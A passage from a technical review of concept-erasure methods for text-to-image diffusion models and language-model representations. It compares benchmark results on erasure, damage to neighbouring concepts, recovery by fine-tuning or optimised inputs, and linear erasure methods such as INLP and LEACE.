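EraseDiff balances erasure and preservation in two nested rounds of training. CPE trains small gates attached to the attention layers, so it could equally count as an add-on module. TRUST retrains only the parts of the network most closely linked to the target. SAeUron's averages exclude the concept "castle" because the method's published features don't cover it. The paper's table of averages lists 99.8% direct erasure for STEREO, but STEREO's results for the five targets average 98.5%.

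No method both erased more than 90% on direct prompts and preserved more than 80% of the neighbours. TRUST came closest, erasing 94.2% and preserving 76.4%. Twelve of the thirteen methods preserved more than 85% of the unrelated concepts, so a test without neighbours would have shown little damage from most of them.

The erasure scores depend on CLIP's 65 labels, which include "labrador" and "beagle". If a method turned every dog into a labrador and CLIP labelled each one correctly, the method would score 100% for erasing dogs. Wang and colleagues checked CLIP on 500 labelled images and found that it recognised 97.0% of the targets. But CLIP only had to tell the five targets apart in that check, which is much easier than choosing between the labels "dog" and "labrador".

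### Large differences within a family

UCE and RECE belong to the same class by both strategy and level, and RECE starts from UCE's equation. But RECE erased far more than UCE and preserved only 56.1% of the neighbours, compared with 88.6% for UCE. RECE's extra search for embeddings that still produce the target probably explains part of the gap. RECE could also change the model more because the term that keeps the weights close to their old values had a strength of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for UCE.

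UCE's leakage varied widely between targets. It averaged 10.5% across five targets, with a standard deviation of 23.4 percentage points. Because leakage can't be negative, such a large spread around such a small average is possible only if nearly all of the total comes from one target. UCE therefore leaked about half the time on that target and hardly ever on the other four.

The generation-time methods, which leave the model's weights unchanged, differ just as widely. SLD leaked on 0.5% of indirect prompts and SEOT on 24.5%. Wang and colleagues ran SLD with its maximum preset, which uses a very high guidance strength and intervenes from the first denoising step. The weaker presets suppress much less, so SLD's place in the table depends as much on the preset as on generation-time intervention.

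SAFREE's result reflects its list of unwanted phrases. Wang and colleagues gave it twelve phrases for each target, including synonyms and sub-breeds. When the target was dog, the neighbours it was supposed to preserve were all dogs too, so some of SAFREE's apparent damage may be erasure it was instructed to perform.

Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to how broadly a method disturbs the model's activations. They say SLD and STEREO damage neighbours because they act broadly, while SEOT and SAeUron let the target leak because they act narrowly. This explanation fits SEOT but not SAeUron, which moved activations about ten times as far as the fine-tuning methods did, according to the paper's appendix. SAeUron also preserved only 4.3% of dog's neighbours but 85.6% of cat's, so it can't be classed as simply broad or narrow.

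### Testing the survey's predictions

Four of the thirteen methods (AdvUnlearn, STEREO, RECE and CPE) search for inputs that bring the target back and then erase those too. They averaged 99.0% on direct prompts, compared with 86.7% for the other nine. SLD was the only other method to exceed 95%. These results fit well with the survey's prediction that adversarial training makes erasure more effective, although Wang and colleagues divide these methods between two families.

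The prediction about damage is less reliable. The four methods preserved 54.4% of neighbours on average, compared with 71.7% for the others, but most of that gap comes from STEREO. Without it, the remaining three average 66.5%. The survey's tables are also an uncertain guide to AdvUnlearn, which trains the text encoder. Its direct erasure matches the "high" in the table by level, but its preservation of neighbours and unrelated concepts is closer to the "moderate" utility in the table by strategy than to the "low–moderate" in the table by level.

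The comparison can barely test whether add-on modules cause the least damage, because CPE is the only one it includes. CPE preserved more unrelated concepts than any other method, but fewer neighbouring concepts than five of them.

### Descriptions and similar concepts in EMMA

Results from five everyday targets may not extend to faces, styles or logos. Wei and colleagues' benchmark, EMMA, tests five methods on 206 targets: 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artistic styles, 30 brand logos and 7 kinds of harmful content. They prompt each model with the target's name and with descriptions that avoid it. For example, one description of a dog mentions a playful companion that wags its tail and wants a walk. Four English speakers matched a sample of the descriptions to one of five concepts and chose correctly about nine times out of ten.

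For objects, the table shows how often the target was absent from the images and how often the model still drew other objects.

| Model | Target absent, name | Target absent, long description | Random objects drawn | Similar objects drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 5.7% | 23.2% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| Concept Ablation | 16.5% | 21.2% | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| ESD | 89.7% | 61.7% | 87.8% | 74.6% |
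| UCE | 82.6% | 73.8% | 93.4% | 86.0% |
| MACE | 98.6% | 70.5% | 91.6% | 79.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 7.3% | 21.6% | 92.9% | 92.8% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 5.8% | 21.2% | 75.0% | 80.3% |

MACE almost always removed an object requested by name, but the object still appeared in 29.5% of images made from long descriptions. UCE did worse than MACE on names but slightly better on descriptions. Wei and colleagues write that ESD and UCE did best on implicit prompts for objects, but ESD did worse than MACE on synonyms and short and long descriptions.

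ESD, UCE and MACE all did more damage to objects similar to the erased one than to random objects. Forget-Me-Not erased no objects, but it still made Stable Diffusion 2.1 much less reliable at drawing random objects.

#### The best method changes with the kind of target

Both surveys put UCE and MACE in the same class, and the two methods erased artistic styles by name almost equally well, at 95.3% for UCE and 96.4% for MACE. But MACE did less damage to similar styles, which the model produced in 68.7% of cases before erasure, 58.1% after MACE and 30.2% after UCE. For objects, UCE preserved similar concepts better than MACE, so someone who relied on those results to choose between them would pick the more damaging method for erasing a painter's style.

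Concept Ablation's results varied even more. It raised the share of images without the named target by 11 percentage points for objects, but by 61 points for celebrities and 54 for styles. Semantic scope, the third axis of the survey's scheme, therefore affects performance, but its effect depends on the method.

Results on prompts that describe a target instead of naming it are hard to compare between kinds of target. The original model already failed to draw the right celebrity for more than 90% of descriptions, so every method looks successful on celebrities. For harmful content, 60.6% of the images the original model made from long descriptions passed the detectors. The best method, ESD, raised this only to 70.7%, although it reached 80.5% when prompts named the content directly.

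The object scores also depend on a classifier that is much less reliable on images from edited models, which are the images the benchmark needs it for. Wei and colleagues compared the classifier's labels with labels that people had assigned to samples of images. The number of labels shared by both sources, divided by the total number of different labels, was 0.97 for the original model but only 0.65 to 0.70 for models edited with MACE, UCE or ESD. Small differences between methods in the table may therefore not be real.

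### Does remapping beat optimisation?

Wei and colleagues conclude that remapping methods (ESD, UCE and MACE) outperform optimisation-based ones (Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not) by a large margin. ESD is trained too, with nearly the same total compute as Concept Ablation according to the benchmark's supplement, so the result does not show that formulas work better than training. On objects, ESD erased 89.7% by name and Concept Ablation 16.5%, a gap of more than 70 percentage points between two trained methods.

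Concept Ablation was also at a disadvantage because Wei and colleagues used its simpler variant, which had done worse on some characters in Kumari and colleagues' own tests. Forget-Me-Not ran on a different version of Stable Diffusion from the other four. The margin nearly disappears for styles. Concept Ablation preserved similar styles in 27.7% of cases, compared with 20.0% for ESD and 30.2% for UCE.

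Comparing ESD with UCE is a somewhat fairer test of training against formulas, because both remap the target. On objects, ESD erased more when prompts named the object, while UCE erased more when prompts described it and preserved more similar objects. But the two used different anchors, with ESD mapping a cat to an empty prompt and UCE mapping it to "animal". MACE mapped every object to "sky". Even the comparison of ESD with UCE doesn't isolate the effect of training versus formulas, because the choice of anchor alone can change both erasure and damage.

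### Computing cost, image quality and bias

Stable Diffusion took about 2.5 seconds per image in EMMA, and the edited models took 4 to 20 seconds. The extra time comes mainly from the code, since the methods leave nothing extra running and four of the five need the same number of calculations per image as the original model. Wei and colleagues attribute the delays to details such as UCE's own sampling loop and ESD's swapping of networks. UCE's time ranged from 5.1 seconds for harmful content to 19.8 for logos, although the edited model is the same size in both cases. The fifth method, Concept Ablation, needed more calculations because the program ran it with more denoising steps.

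Wei and colleagues also report that most methods maintain or improve image quality, which they measured as the FID between everyday photographs and images made from the benchmark's own prompts. A lower FID normally means better images, and for celebrities it fell from 130.0 to 84.2 after ESD. But everyday photographs rarely look like celebrity portraits, so a model can also lower this score by drawing fewer portraits. FID on ordinary captions, which most other papers use, avoids this problem.

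The bias test is unusual in erasure research. Wei and colleagues generated images from neutral prompts, such as "a person walking down a street", and from versions that specified a man, a woman or an ethnicity. They measured whether the neutral images looked more like those of men than of women, and more like those of White people than of Black or Asian people. A score above zero indicates a bias towards men or White people.

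| Comparison | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | ESD, range over five kinds of target |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.005 | 0.007 to 0.014 |
| White and Black people | 0.031 | 0.024 to 0.028 |
| White and Asian people | 0.021 | 0.015 to 0.021 |

In Wei and colleagues' scores, ESD consistently amplified gender bias, but ethnic bias fell or stayed the same, although they write that ESD consistently amplifies both. ESD's gender bias showed almost no change on a second measure, which compares the structure of images instead of their meaning. UCE and MACE had mixed results, with no pattern that their shared class could explain. Forget-Me-Not reduced bias for every kind of target, but it started from a model with much higher ethnic scores, so there was more ethnic bias to reduce.

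### How much do strategy, strength and target explain?

In the thirteen-method comparison, the family labels have essentially no predictive value. The three families account for 3% of the variation between methods in neighbour preservation and 5% in direct erasure, with variation measured as the sum of squared differences from the average. Sorting the same methods at random into three groups of the same sizes would account for about 17% on average. These estimates are rough because the comparison covers only thirteen methods.

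The individual method matters much more than its class. Wang and colleagues give separate results for six methods (ESD, SalUn, EraseDiff, AdvUnlearn, STEREO and SEOT) on all five targets. The next table breaks down the variation in those results.

| Result | Choice of method | Choice of target | Combination of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct erasure | 51% | 29% | 21% |
| Neighbour preservation | 81% | 9% | 10% |
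| Neighbour preservation without STEREO | 41% | 30% | 29% |

STEREO's heavy damage dominates the second row. Without STEREO, the target matters nearly as much as the method, plausibly because some targets overlap more with their neighbours than others do. The target also affects how much a method erases at fixed settings. Among the additional targets, ESD erased snake on 97.9% of direct prompts but tree on only 39.7%.

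In each benchmark, every method ran at only one strength, so the results can't show whether differences between methods come from their design or their strength setting. Gandikota and colleagues ran ESD at different strengths and found that the setting can matter a great deal. A fair comparison would run every method at several strengths and measure the damage at equal levels of erasure.

The thirteen-method results happen to include two approximate comparisons of this kind, each with one method from every family. The percentages in the last three columns are for preserved neighbours.

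| Direct erasure | Closed-form | Fine-tuning | Generation-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% to 83% | UCE, 88.6% | ESD, 80.6% | SEOT, 85.1% |
| 99% to 100% | RECE, 56.1% | CPE, 71.9% | SLD, 58.8% |

At similar levels of erasure, the families differ by 8 points in the first row and 16 in the second. From the first row to the second, preservation falls by 32 points for the closed-form family, 26 for the generation-time family and 9 for the fine-tuning family. Fine-tuning preserves the least in the first row and the most in the second. How much a method erases therefore seems to predict its damage better than its family does.

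Methods that erase the same amount can still differ in how much they damage. AdvUnlearn and STEREO both use adversarial fine-tuning and both erased 98.5% on direct prompts, but AdvUnlearn preserved 71.5% of the neighbours and STEREO only 18.0%. AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder with a loss term that protects harmless prompts, while STEREO suppresses every direction spanned by the adversarial inputs it finds. Such differences in training can matter more than the method's family or the amount erased, and they aren't visible from a label such as "adversarial training".

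## Does a method's class predict whether the concept is gone or only hard to reach?

The benchmarks so far count how often an edited model draws the target when a prompt names or hints at it. A low count can mean that the model can no longer draw a horse, for example, or only that it doesn't draw one when someone types "horse". The difference matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because other people can then give the model unusual inputs, change how it generates pictures or train it further.

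### Disrupted guidance and lowered probability

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, describe two ways in which an erasure could work. In "guidance-based avoidance", the model steers away from the target when the prompt asks for it, but the underlying knowledge may survive. In "destruction-based removal", the model becomes less likely to generate such pictures at all. (This is removal from what the model can draw, which is not the same as removing the influence of particular training images.)

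Bayes' rule separates the two:

$$P(x\mid c)\propto P(x)\,P(c\mid x)$$

$P(x)$ is the probability that the model generates the image $x$ without a prompt, and $P(c\mid x)$ measures how well the image fits the concept $c$, here the word "horse". Avoidance disturbs $P(c\mid x)$ but leaves $P(x)$ unchanged for horse pictures, so another input may still produce them. Removal lowers $P(x)$ for horse pictures. Guidance would then still steer the image towards a horse, but the model would produce the closest image it can still generate, perhaps a donkey.

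A method's derivation doesn't settle whether the method removes a concept or only makes it hard to reach. ESD's loss trains only the prediction for the target's prompt, and Lu, Kriplani and colleagues regard the method as guidance-based. Yet its derivation starts by lowering $P(x)$ for images of the target, which sounds like removal.

The study tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten kinds of object and three painters as targets. Two of the methods are crude forms of training. Gradient ascent reverses the ordinary training loss, and the task vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the target more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the target under several kinds of test, and how often it recognised unrelated concepts.

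| Method | Target named | Altered prompts | Optimised embeddings | Picture begun by original model | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 21.0% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 10.3% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
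| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful in the first column, but recovery in the third ranges from 0.6% to 71.2%. Optimisation strategy predicts recovery poorly. ESD-x and gradient ascent both train on a loss, but the target returned about two thirds of the time after ESD-x and almost never after gradient ascent. Intervention level is a slightly better predictor. Optimised embeddings recovered the target only half as often from ESD-u, which changes the deeper layers, as from ESD-x, though extra noise recovered it about equally often from both.

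The three methods that best withstood optimised embeddings also did the most harm to unrelated concepts. A badly damaged model draws fewer recognisable objects of any kind, which could make an erasure look more thorough than it is. But after gradient ascent, the model could still draw unrelated concepts about half the time, so general damage can't explain a recovery rate of 0.6%.

No single test was enough to show whether a concept was gone. STEREO resisted altered prompts best. The target appeared in only 3.2% of its images when the original model carried out the first five of 50 denoising steps, but in 21.2% when the original model carried out the first ten. In some cases, extra noise brought back a church that searches for inputs had failed to recover. A test in which models filled in a missing part of a picture distinguished the methods less well. The classifier recognised the target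 in 62% to 69% of the results, but its input also included the part of the picture that had not been removed.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues also looked at what replaces the target as an erasure gets stronger. Gradient ascent and the task vector tended to settle on one consistent substitute, while ESD produced more varied images. This difference is expected from the two mechanisms, but the researchers acknowledge that a guidance-based method can also settle on one substitute. They also don't treat the division as absolute, because STEREO and the task vector behave differently from test to test. The NeurIPS version of *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* adds another probe in which a classifier guides the generation.

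### The smallest push that brings the concept back

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, 2025) counts an image as forgotten when the model can no longer generate it with a reasonable likelihood. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues sketch a proof that extra noise gives an erased concept a nonzero probability of returning, but the proof assumes that traces of the concept remain. Random noise also gives almost any picture some tiny chance of appearing, so a definition of forgetting has to depend on how large that chance is.

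Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, uses a "least-action audit" to try to measure how hard an erased concept is to reach. The audit generates a picture from the target's prompt with the model's weights fixed, and it can push the latent slightly at each denoising step. Each push is scored as half its squared size. The audit searches for the series of pushes with the lowest total score that ends in a picture of the target, and that total is called the barrier. In the stricter version, two different image-recognition models, CLIP and DINOv2, must both recognise the target, since a search against only one might find a picture that the model wrongly classifies as the target.

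To see why this cost measures a probability, imagine running the model a huge number of times and keeping only the runs that end with a horse. If these make up a share $P(E)$ of all runs, each of them is $1/P(E)$ times as likely among the kept runs as it was before. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the kept runs and all runs is the average logarithm of this ratio, which is $-\log P(E)$. Any other way of making every run end with a horse departs further from the model's normal behaviour. For a random process of this kind, the divergence also equals the average cost of the pushes that bring it about, so

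$$-\log P(E)=\min_u\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac12\int_0^T\lVert u_\tau\rVert^2\,d\tau\right]$$

Here $u_\tau$ is the push at time $\tau$, $T$ is the length of the process, and the minimum is taken over all pushes that always lead to the target. The rarer the concept, the more pushing it needs.

Zhu's program can't compute this exactly because it searches without random noise and finds one fixed series of pushes for each starting point. To see the difference, suppose that generating a picture meant drawing a single number from a standard bell curve, and that a horse appeared whenever the number exceeded a threshold $a$. A fixed push from the average, 0, to $a$ takes an effort of $a^2/2$.

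| Threshold | Probability of a horse | Exact barrier | Cost of fixed push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 15.1 | 12.5 |

The two measures differ but rank the three cases in the same order. Zhu also relies on the order of the barriers, not their size.

### Barriers and leakage by method

With CLIP alone as the detector, the mean barrier across eight artistic styles and five kinds of object was 257.6 for ESD (5 models), 145.9 for UCE (13 models) and 4.2 for SLD (13 models), compared with about zero for the original model. In the stricter version, the search produced a confirmed picture of the target for all eight UCE models tested, but for only two of the five ESD models.

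Zhu then compared the barriers with results from ordinary use. For nudity, Zhu generated 1,500 images per model from explicit prompts and counted the nudity in them with a detector that had no part in the audit. The last column shows the same measurement on 931 prompts from the I2P benchmark, most of which are less explicit.

| Model | Nudity barrier | Leakage, explicit prompts | Leakage, I2P prompts |
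|---|---|---|---|
| Original | about 0 | 88.2% | 19.7% |
| SLD | about 0 | 85.5% | 14.1% |
| UCE | 3.9 | 16.4% | 9.9% |
| ESD | 75.5 | 9.8% | 1.9% |
| RECE | 224.5 | 1.4% | 1.4% |

RECE does not fit the ranking by class that the first three methods seem to support, which puts training first, closed-form editing second and generation-time intervention last. It belongs to the same class as UCE but had the highest barrier and leaked least. On three objects, its barriers averaged 277.3, compared with 107.4 for UCE.

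A repair experiment also shows that leakage can change while a model's class stays the same. Zhu applied a further closed-form edit to the UCE model, aimed at the routes to nudity that the audit had found. Leakage fell from 16.2% to none in 1,500 images, and the barrier rose from about 0 to 245. Targeting those routes explains only part of the improvement, because edits in random directions also reduced leakage to 1.4%. On RECE's church model, however, random edits raised leakage from 7.1% to 8.8%, while edits based on the audit lowered it to 2.1%.

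In all 18 pairs of erasures of the same concept that Zhu compared, the one with the higher barrier leaked less. Eleven of those pairs were easy to order because they included SLD, which had a barrier near zero and leaked heavily. A much simpler measure, how far an edit had moved the key and value weights, ordered 18 out of 19 pairs correctly. Unlike that measure, the audit doesn't need the original weights and also works for methods that don't change the weights.

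### What a barrier can't tell

The size of a barrier is a poor estimate of probability. ESD produced nude pictures in 9.8% of images, although its barrier of 75.5 for nudity would imply about one in $10^{33}$. Barriers also shrink with more searching. The barrier for RECE's church model fell from 240 to 146 when the search was two and a half times as long. The bell-curve example shows that a search without noise doesn't guarantee upper bounds on the exact barriers, though Zhu describes the computed values that way.

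The ranking is more reliable, though less so than Zhu suggests. The paper reports that longer searches leave it unchanged, but the printed figures for three models change order. RECE's church model had the lowest barrier of the three at first (240, against 249 and 250) and the highest after the longer search (146, against 122 and 143). Repeated searches on the same model can differ by 8 to 38, so only large gaps are informative. Comparisons between concepts are also risky. UCE's barrier for gas pumps was 286, higher than RECE's for nudity, yet UCE still leaked gas pumps in 26% of images.

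Almost all of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Zhu repeated a small part of the study on a related, compressed model with the same text encoder and latent space. Models such as FLUX normally generate pictures without adding noise along the way, so the audit would need a different definition of probability to apply to them.

The barrier also measures something narrower than whether the concept is gone. Zhu takes a high barrier to mean that the concept has been removed from the model's generative process, but the audit always keeps the target's prompt in place. A model that only maps the word "horse" to something else could therefore also have a high barrier. The audit's ESD models were ESD-x. Using optimised embeddings, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues recovered the target from ESD-x 65.9% of the time and from RECE 58.2% of the time.

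These results are compatible because, after RECE, a model rarely draws the target from an ordinary prompt but can still draw it from other inputs. Zhu recognises such cases and recommends using the audit together with attacks on the prompt. The audit may also explain why RECE did badly when the original model began the picture. In the models Zhu examined, almost all of the pushing happened in the early, noisy steps, which the original model ran in that test.

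### Why SLD fails in one study and succeeds in another

SLD was one of the most effective methods in Wang and colleagues' comparison of thirteen methods, but it hardly worked in Zhu's study.

| | Wang and colleagues | Zhu |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Dog, bear, horse, cat, castle | Nudity, church, parachute, garbage truck |
| Prompts | Name the target | Name the target |
| Guidance strength | 5,000 | 1.0 |
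| What counts as leakage of an object | Target is the best of 65 labels | Target is among the five best labels |
| Leakage | 0.4% | 85.5% for nudity, 97% to 100% for objects |

The kind of target can't explain the gap, because SLD failed on Zhu's objects as well as on nudity. The directness of the prompts can't explain it either, since both studies named the target. Zhu's rule for counting objects is more lenient, so a building that only somewhat resembles a church can count as leakage. This rule probably also contributes to UCE's 85.9% leakage for churches, which is far above the rates in other studies. But it doesn't affect the nudity results, because Zhu counted nudity with a different kind of detector.

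Guidance strength is the most likely cause. Wang and colleagues used SLD's maximum preset, which has a strength of 5,000 (Appendix H of their paper), while Zhu used a strength of 1.0. If both numbers refer to the same setting in the SLD formula, the earlier numerical example shows how much the difference could matter. A strength of 1 gives a correction factor of only 0.1 and lowers the guided prediction from 3.95 to 3.5, which barely disturbs the horse. A strength of 5,000 raises the factor to its cap of 1 and lowers the prediction to −0.55, which steers away from the horse. Nobody has run both settings on the same targets, so this remains an inference.

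Zhu interprets SLD's results differently, as a sign that the concept is intact and that suppression depends on the prompt, because SLD's leakage was six times as high on explicit prompts as on I2P prompts. But the original model's rate also rose, by a factor of 4.5, so most of the change comes from the prompts. Leakage also rose about fivefold for ESD, which edits weights, even though Zhu describes such methods as stable.

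The 85.5% figure comes from one method at a weak setting, so it is little evidence about generation-time intervention as a class. Zhu didn't measure the barrier at the maximum preset, and a stronger setting might raise it considerably.

### Does an erasure survive ordinary fine-tuning?

People who download an image model often train it a little further, for instance to draw their own dog. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such harmless training brings an erased concept back. They erased guns, nudity or Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then trained each edited model for 200 steps on four pictures of a dog, using three common techniques (DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion).

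The table shows how often ordinary prompts produced the target before this training and, as a range, after the three techniques.

| Method | Gun, before | Gun, after | Nudity, before | Nudity, after | Van Gogh, before | Van Gogh, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 6–24% | 44% | 34–57% | 2% | 6–10% |
| UCE | 8% | 10–14% | 28% | 53–58% | 2% | 2–6% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 26% | 28–32% | 52% | 70–83% | 32% | 34–42% |
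| SPM | 22% | 24–30% | 44% | 52–60% | 42% | 50% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 10–14% | 2% | 17–30% | 2% | 8–10% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 4–8% | 12% | 12–14% | 8% | 8–10% |
| SHACE | 0% | 2–6% | 2% | 2–6% | 0% | 0–6% |

Whether ESD, which uses training, or UCE, which uses closed-form editing, lasted better depended on the target. After DreamBooth training, guns returned in 24% of images with ESD and 10% with UCE. For nudity, UCE lost about half of its effect, as the rate rose from 28% to 54%, while with ESD it rose only from 44% to 50%.

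Small differences in the table mean little, because each test seems to have used about 50 images (most of the rates are multiples of two percentage points). The nudity rates are also hard to compare with those in other studies, because the detector counts exposed feet, armpits and bellies as nudity.

An erasure could be both strong and fragile. Co-Erasing, which uses pictures of the target as well as text, had almost eliminated nudity before the extra training. After DreamBooth training, its failure rate on prompts altered to get around the erasure rose from 12% to 77%. ResAlign simulates later fine-tuning while it erases, and its failure rate on ordinary prompts changed least, although it started higher than Co-Erasing's for all three targets.

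#### Protecting some attention heads

SHACE is Li, Xiong and colleagues' own method. An attention layer contains several heads, which do similar calculations in parallel with separate weights. The researchers found that some heads keep nearly the same output during ordinary fine-tuning, and that when an erased model is fine-tuned, these heads tend to end up closest to the original model. SHACE therefore leaves the 30 most stable heads in the cross-attention layers unchanged and erases the concept by changing the other weights. Its loss uses the same reversed guidance as ESD.

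After DreamBooth training, guns returned in 34% of images with no heads protected and in 6% with the 30 stable heads protected. When 30 random heads or the 30 least stable heads were protected instead, the rate was 4%. Protecting some heads clearly helped on ordinary prompts, but which heads were protected made no visible difference.

The choice of which heads to protect mattered more for altered prompts, which produced guns in 16% of images when the stable heads were protected and 42% when random heads were. Most of that gap existed before the fine-tuning, when the rates were 10% and 34%. The experiment therefore supports limiting which weights an erasure can change more than it supports the theory about stable heads.

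Adding the same protection to ESD reduced the return of guns after DreamBooth training from 24% to 10%. The original and protected versions have the same loss and would get the same labels in the three-axis scheme. They differ in which weights could change, but the scheme's intervention levels are too coarse to show this.

#### Training on the target itself

Fine-tuning on pictures of the erased concept is a harder test. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) report that concepts erased with UCE and ESD often return in good quality after a little of this training. They conclude that these methods suppress a concept without eliminating it.

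That conclusion is plausible, but the concept's return alone doesn't establish it. A model that already draws animals well might learn horses quickly from a few examples even if it had never seen one. To tell whether the edited model kept the concept or learned it anew, researchers would need to compare it with a model whose training data never contained the concept. The distinction matters less to someone worried about misuse, because the concept is available again either way. Li, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that SHACE, like other methods that edit weights, offers no general guarantee against this kind of relearning.

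### Should permanence be a fourth axis?

The three-axis scheme does not capture any of these results, since methods with the same labels can differ widely in how easily the target concept can be recovered. A developer about to publish weights would want to know about these differences, which is a reason to add an axis for permanence.

Methods are hard to classify by permanence because it depends on the test and the target concept. RECE looks durable if we count leakage on ordinary prompts, but fragile if we search for other inputs that bring the concept back. With UCE, the target stayed erased under fine-tuning when it was a gun but not when it was nudity. The existing axes describe how a method works, so a reader can usually classify a new method from its description, but can't predict from it how often the target will return after fine-tuning.

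A classification can include one part of permanence, which is whether the released files still contain the original weights, as they do with SLD or a separate SPM. This distinction would also capture most of what the scheme misses by having no class for generation-time intervention. But removing the original weights is only a minimum requirement for permanence, because a concept may be easy to recover even without them.

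Evaluations should measure whatever a method's class does not predict about permanence. Li, Xiong and colleagues propose measuring "erasure persistence" alongside how much a method erases and how well it preserves everything else. Anyone reporting a persistence score would need to state the target, the setting and the kind of test, since changing any of these can reverse the ranking of two methods.

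## Does the classification fit language models and internal representations?

The term "concept erasure" is older than its use for image generators. *MPSelectTune* (2026) traces it to a 2022 method, Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure, which removes a concept from the internal vectors that a model uses to make predictions. In this line of work, the concept is usually an attribute, such as a person's gender. A company that sorts job applications with a language model might want vectors that show an applicant's profession but not their gender.

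### Iterative nullspace projection

The work began with word embeddings. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues took the differences between pairs of words such as "he" and "she" as a gender direction and removed it from the vectors of neutral words. Later tests showed that this only covered up the bias. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore let the data determine the directions. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier with weights $w$ to predict gender from a vector $x$, then removes the direction that the classifier used:

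$$x'=x-\frac{w^{\top}x}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\,w$$

The classifier now gives every word the same score. But other directions may still carry part of the information, so INLP trains another classifier on the new vectors and repeats the process until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still classified 85.0% of the words correctly. The linear classifier's initial 100% is unsurprising because Ravfogel and colleagues had labelled the words by their position along the line from "she" to "he".

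Each round of INLP also removes at least one dimension, along with whatever else it encoded. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that one well-chosen projection protected about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed other words less. Their method, Mean Projection, removes the direction between the two groups' average vectors.

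### LEACE and linear guardedness

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) explain why the averages matter. They call an attribute linearly guarded if, for any convex loss, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. (Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is convex.) They prove that an attribute is linearly guarded exactly when every group has the same average vector. Equal averages are sufficient because replacing each vector with its group's average can't increase a linear predictor's expected convex loss. If all the averages are equal, the predictor then gives the same answer for every vector, so it can't beat the best constant guess.

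Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that moves the vectors least:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW(x-\mu),\qquad W=(\Sigma^{1/2})^{+}$$

$\mu$ is the average of the vectors, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which describes how their coordinates vary together. The formula subtracts $\mu$, and the matrix $W$ then "whitens" the data, rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions. The projection $P$ picks out the part correlated with the attribute, $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from the original vector.

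An example from the paper's appendix has four points. Suppose they represent short biographies, where the first coordinate is 1 for formal writing and −1 for informal writing. The second coordinate adds 1 to the first for a woman and subtracts 1 for a man. The matrices are then

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}1.34&-0.45\\-0.45&0.89\end{pmatrix}$$

Only the second coordinate is correlated with gender, so the direction to remove is $(0,1)$, which becomes $(-0.45,0.89)$ after whitening.

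| Biography | Original | Whitened | Gender direction removed | LEACE result | Mean Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, formal | (1, 2) | (0.45, 1.34) | (0.89, 0.45) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Man, formal | (1, 0) | (1.34, −0.45) | (0.89, 0.45) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Woman, informal | (−1, 0) | (−1.34, 0.45) | (−0.89, −0.45) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| Man, informal | (−1, −2) | (−0.45, −1.34) | (−0.89, −0.45) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |

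Both methods make the women's and men's vectors identical. Mean Projection deletes the whole second coordinate, while LEACE keeps the part of it that reflects formality. The average squared distance the vectors move is 2 for Mean Projection and 1 for LEACE.

The difference in the number of dimensions removed is larger in real models. To erase information about 18 parts of speech from the vectors of the language model BERT, INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left some linear information, while LEACE needed to remove only 17. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender information from BERT's vectors for real biographies, a classifier's accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

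### What LEACE leaves behind

Two groups with equal averages can still differ in ways that a nonlinear classifier can detect. Suppose the men's vectors lie at −1 and 1 on a line and the women's at −2 and 2. Both averages are 0, so gender is linearly guarded and a logistic regression would learn to ignore the vector. But a nonlinear classifier could separate the groups perfectly by squaring each number. A hand-picked threshold at 1.5 would also classify three of the four points correctly, because the guarantee concerns convex losses, not accuracy. The later layers of a neural network are nonlinear, so they could in principle recover the attribute too.

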